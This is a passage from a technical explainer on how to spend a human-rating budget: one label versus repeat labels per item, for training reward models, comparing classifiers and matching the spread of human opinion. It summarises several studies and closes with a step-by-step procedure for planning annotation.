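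Khetan and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the classifier's error, which is lower with single labels when workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. HH-RLHF's flip rate of 24.5% means 75.5% accuracy, so the theory doesn't guarantee an advantage for single labels on data that noisy, although in the experiments single labels did better at much lower accuracy.

Other experiments favour repeat labels when noise is high. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) used deliberately corrupted labels to train classifiers to compare poker hands and read handwritten digits. As they added noise, relabelling old examples became more valuable than labelling new ones, because too many wrong labels degraded the classifier. The simple measure above doesn't predict this because it is based on the assumption that more data can always average out noise, which may not hold for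 a particular learning method on a limited budget.

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) reviews more of this conflicting evidence. Sheng and colleagues (2008) found that repeat labels were better for some decision trees when labels were very noisy. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) found the opposite for fine-tuned language models with realistic noise. Their setup is closer to how developers build reward models, so their result probably deserves more weight.

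*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how to allocate a labeling budget when predicting how a panel of people will label emotions in conversations. Spreading the budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 comparisons, and 14 of the differences were statistically significant. On three datasets, a second extra label on the same item improved predictions only 32–38% as much as the first.

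To answer the question more directly, a researcher could train one reward model on a single rating of every comparison in the MultiPref preference dataset and another on all four ratings of a quarter of the comparisons, then test both on held-out majority votes.

### Finding the more accurate of two classifiers

Dorner and Hardt prove that test sets with one label per item are best for finding the more accurate of two classifiers that choose between two labels, such as safe and unsafe. Reward models are also such classifiers when they pick the better of two responses. The proof requires a sufficiently large labeling budget, but a numerical search over nearly five billion settings found no exception at small budgets.

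Suppose two safety classifiers are 75% and 85% accurate and make independent mistakes. A team can collect 300 labels from raters who are wrong 24.5% of the time. If the team collects one label on each of 300 items, the better classifier scores higher about 93% of the time. If it instead uses the majority vote of three raters on each of 100 items, the better classifier scores higher about 87% of the time. The majority votes are more accurate than single labels, but the smaller test has fewer items on which the classifiers differ.

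The result can fail if raters make more mistakes on the items where the better classifier is right. Suppose 15% of items are difficult medical messages that only the better classifier gets right, and raters label these correctly 65% of the time. Another 10% are easy messages that only the worse classifier gets right, and raters label these correctly 95% of the time. With one label per item, the better classifier is ahead by 4.5 points on the medical messages but behind by 9 points on the easy ones, so the worse classifier scores higher overall. Testing more items makes this wrong result more certain. A vote of 11 raters per item would put the better classifier narrowly ahead.

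Dorner and Hardt name two other exceptions, when items are expensive and when the team cares more about a classifier's exact error rate than about which classifier is better. Their theorem also assumes that each item has one correct label, the one most raters in the population would choose.

### Comparing models with the spread of human opinion

Some evaluators instead want to know whether a model reproduces the range of human answers, for example that 60% of people find a comment toxic and 40% don't. One label can't show that split, so these tests need many more ratings per item.

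*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) studied how many items and ratings are needed, using simulations fitted to real datasets. The researchers simulated a pool of human raters and two models. Model A's responses came from the same distribution as the human ratings, while model B's came from a slightly distorted version of it. Each model and the human pool gave K responses to each of N items. The researchers then checked whether a statistical test would show A to be better than B at the usual 5% significance level.

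One metric was the mean absolute error, which is the average absolute difference between the model's mean response and the human mean on each item. At a fixed budget, the test became more sensitive as ratings per item increased, in some cases up to 100. Even with 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item.

The variance formula leads to a different conclusion because it applies to a plain average, where a rating that is too high on one item cancels one that is too low on another. The mean absolute error drops the sign of each error before averaging, so noise on every item adds to the total.

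Suppose A's true average matches the human average on every item, B's is half a point too high, and individual responses have a standard deviation of 1 point. With one response each, A's expected error is 1.13 and B's is 1.20, so noise almost hides the difference. With 25 responses each, the errors are 0.23 and 0.51. Once the averages are accurate enough to tell A and B apart, more responses help less, and the small number of items becomes the main limit.

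Homan and colleagues found that another metric, the share of items on which A is closer than B to the human average, benefited more from adding items than from adding raters per item. More raters make the average for each item more precise, but this often doesn't change which of the two is closer. For example, if A's error on an item changes from 0.10 to 0.11 while B's stays at 0.12, A is still closer.

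### Large panels on very few items

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the simulation to categories and searched for the smallest budget that could distinguish the two models, trying budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and up to 500 ratings per item. The table shows the results for accuracy against the most common human label and for total variation, which compares the full split of answers. Each number of items is the budget divided by the ratings per item.

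| Dataset | Accuracy: budget | Ratings per item | Items | Total variation: budget | Ratings per item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| D3code (offensive text) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Jobs, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
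| Jobs, third question | 500 | 100 | 5 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

When the metric was accuracy, one or two ratings per item worked best on four of the five datasets, which fits Dorner and Hardt's theorem. When it was total variation, the best designs used many raters on a few items.

Six conversations are too few for a safety test. Such small designs work in the simulation because model B is slightly wrong on nearly every item, so almost any item can reveal the problem. A real model may handle most topics well but fail badly on self-harm, and six conversations could easily miss that. The best number of ratings per item also depended on the statistical method. For total variation on these datasets, confidence intervals were narrowest with one to eight ratings per item, fewer than the 40–240 that gave the strongest significance tests.

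In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) write that one, three or five raters per item are often too few and that about 1,000 well-allocated ratings can give reproducible results. The first claim applies to measuring the range of opinion. For accuracy, they recommend adding items rather than raters. Whether 1,000 ratings are enough depends on how different the models are. The researchers haven't tested either claim by collecting new ratings with the recommended design, which they say would exceed their budget.

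### Keeping track of who gave each rating

These simulations treat every rating as coming from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, May 2026) drops that assumption. The researchers resampled real ratings from three datasets and, where the design allowed, followed each rater across items. In DICES, all 123 raters scored all 350 conversations, so the researchers could resample whole raters. In Toxicity, the same people rated batches of 20 comments, so the researchers resampled batches and then the raters within them.

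The table shows the smallest budget that detected the difference between the models, with the best number of ratings per item in brackets.

| Dataset and metric | Ignoring who gave each rating | Following raters across items |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |
| Toxicity, KL divergence | 500 (1) | 2,500 (40) |
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
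| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |

(Mean absolute error and KL divergence here both compare the split of the model's answers with the split of human answers.)

The fivefold rise for accuracy on Toxicity has the same cause as the S/J term in the variance formula. With one rating per comment and batches of 20, a budget of 500 ratings comes from only 25 people, and each person's habits affect 20 comments. The size of the rise is uncertain because the researchers tested only budgets of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. The required budget may have grown by anything from two to ten times.

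Depending on the metric, the best number of ratings per item ranged from 1 to 100, the most tested. Single ratings weren't always best for accuracy. On DICES, 40 per conversation worked best, although *Forest vs Tree* had found one to be best on the same dataset. The two studies simulate raters and distort model B in different ways, so it is safer for a team to run the simulation on its own pilot data than to copy the best number from either study. Google has published the software.

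### A procedure for planning the ratings

1. **Run a pilot with overlap.** Have at least three raters score each of about 200 items, using 20 or more raters in all. Assign items at random so that severity doesn't get mixed up with difficulty. Give each rater a few items twice and a few with known answers. Dorner and Hardt, who favour single labels for the main test, also recommend such a pilot for finding ambiguities in the task and adjusting the instructions.

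2. **Estimate the sources of variation.** Calculate V, S and D. If raters scored different items, a mixed-effects model can separate the three. The repeated items show how much of D is passing error, and the known answers show whether raters make the same mistakes. If they do, or if they are applying different rules, rewrite the instructions and repeat the pilot before buying more ratings.

3. **Decide what the ratings are for.** The same pilot can justify one rating per item or several dozen, so this has to come before the budget.

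4. **Allocate the main budget.** The table gives starting points.

| Purpose | Ratings per item | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable score for each item, as in a calibration set | Solve for k | Check for shared errors |
| An average score or failure rate | One, if items are cheap | Use many distinct raters, and correct for false alarms |
| Training a reward model | One, if new pairs are cheap | Consider repeats if the flip rate is very high |
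| Finding the more accurate classifier | One | Check that raters aren't worse where the better classifier is right |
| Matching the spread of human opinion | Often 10 or more | Simulate from the pilot, and keep enough items to cover every important topic |

5. **Keep some overlap in the main data.** Even when one rating per item is best, send perhaps 5–10% of items to a second rater. Otherwise the team can't tell whether reliability has changed since the pilot.

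6. **Send contested items to more raters.** A team that wants a vote of three can ask two people first and a third only if they disagree. The result is always the same as a full vote of three, but it takes an average of 2.2 labels when raters err 10% of the time and 2.4 when they err 24.5% of the time. At the higher rate, this gives 0.21 of an error-free label per label spent, better than 0.16 for a full vote but still below 0.26 for single labels. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a more flexible version, which stops collecting labels for an image once the estimated confidence in its label is high enough. In simulations, this allowed about 50% more images on the same budget in one setting and 23% more in another. For a failure rate, the team should apply the same rule to flagged and passed outputs, since rechecking only the flagged ones can only lower the rate.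 If raters still split evenly after several more labels, someone responsible for the policy should decide what the label ought to be.
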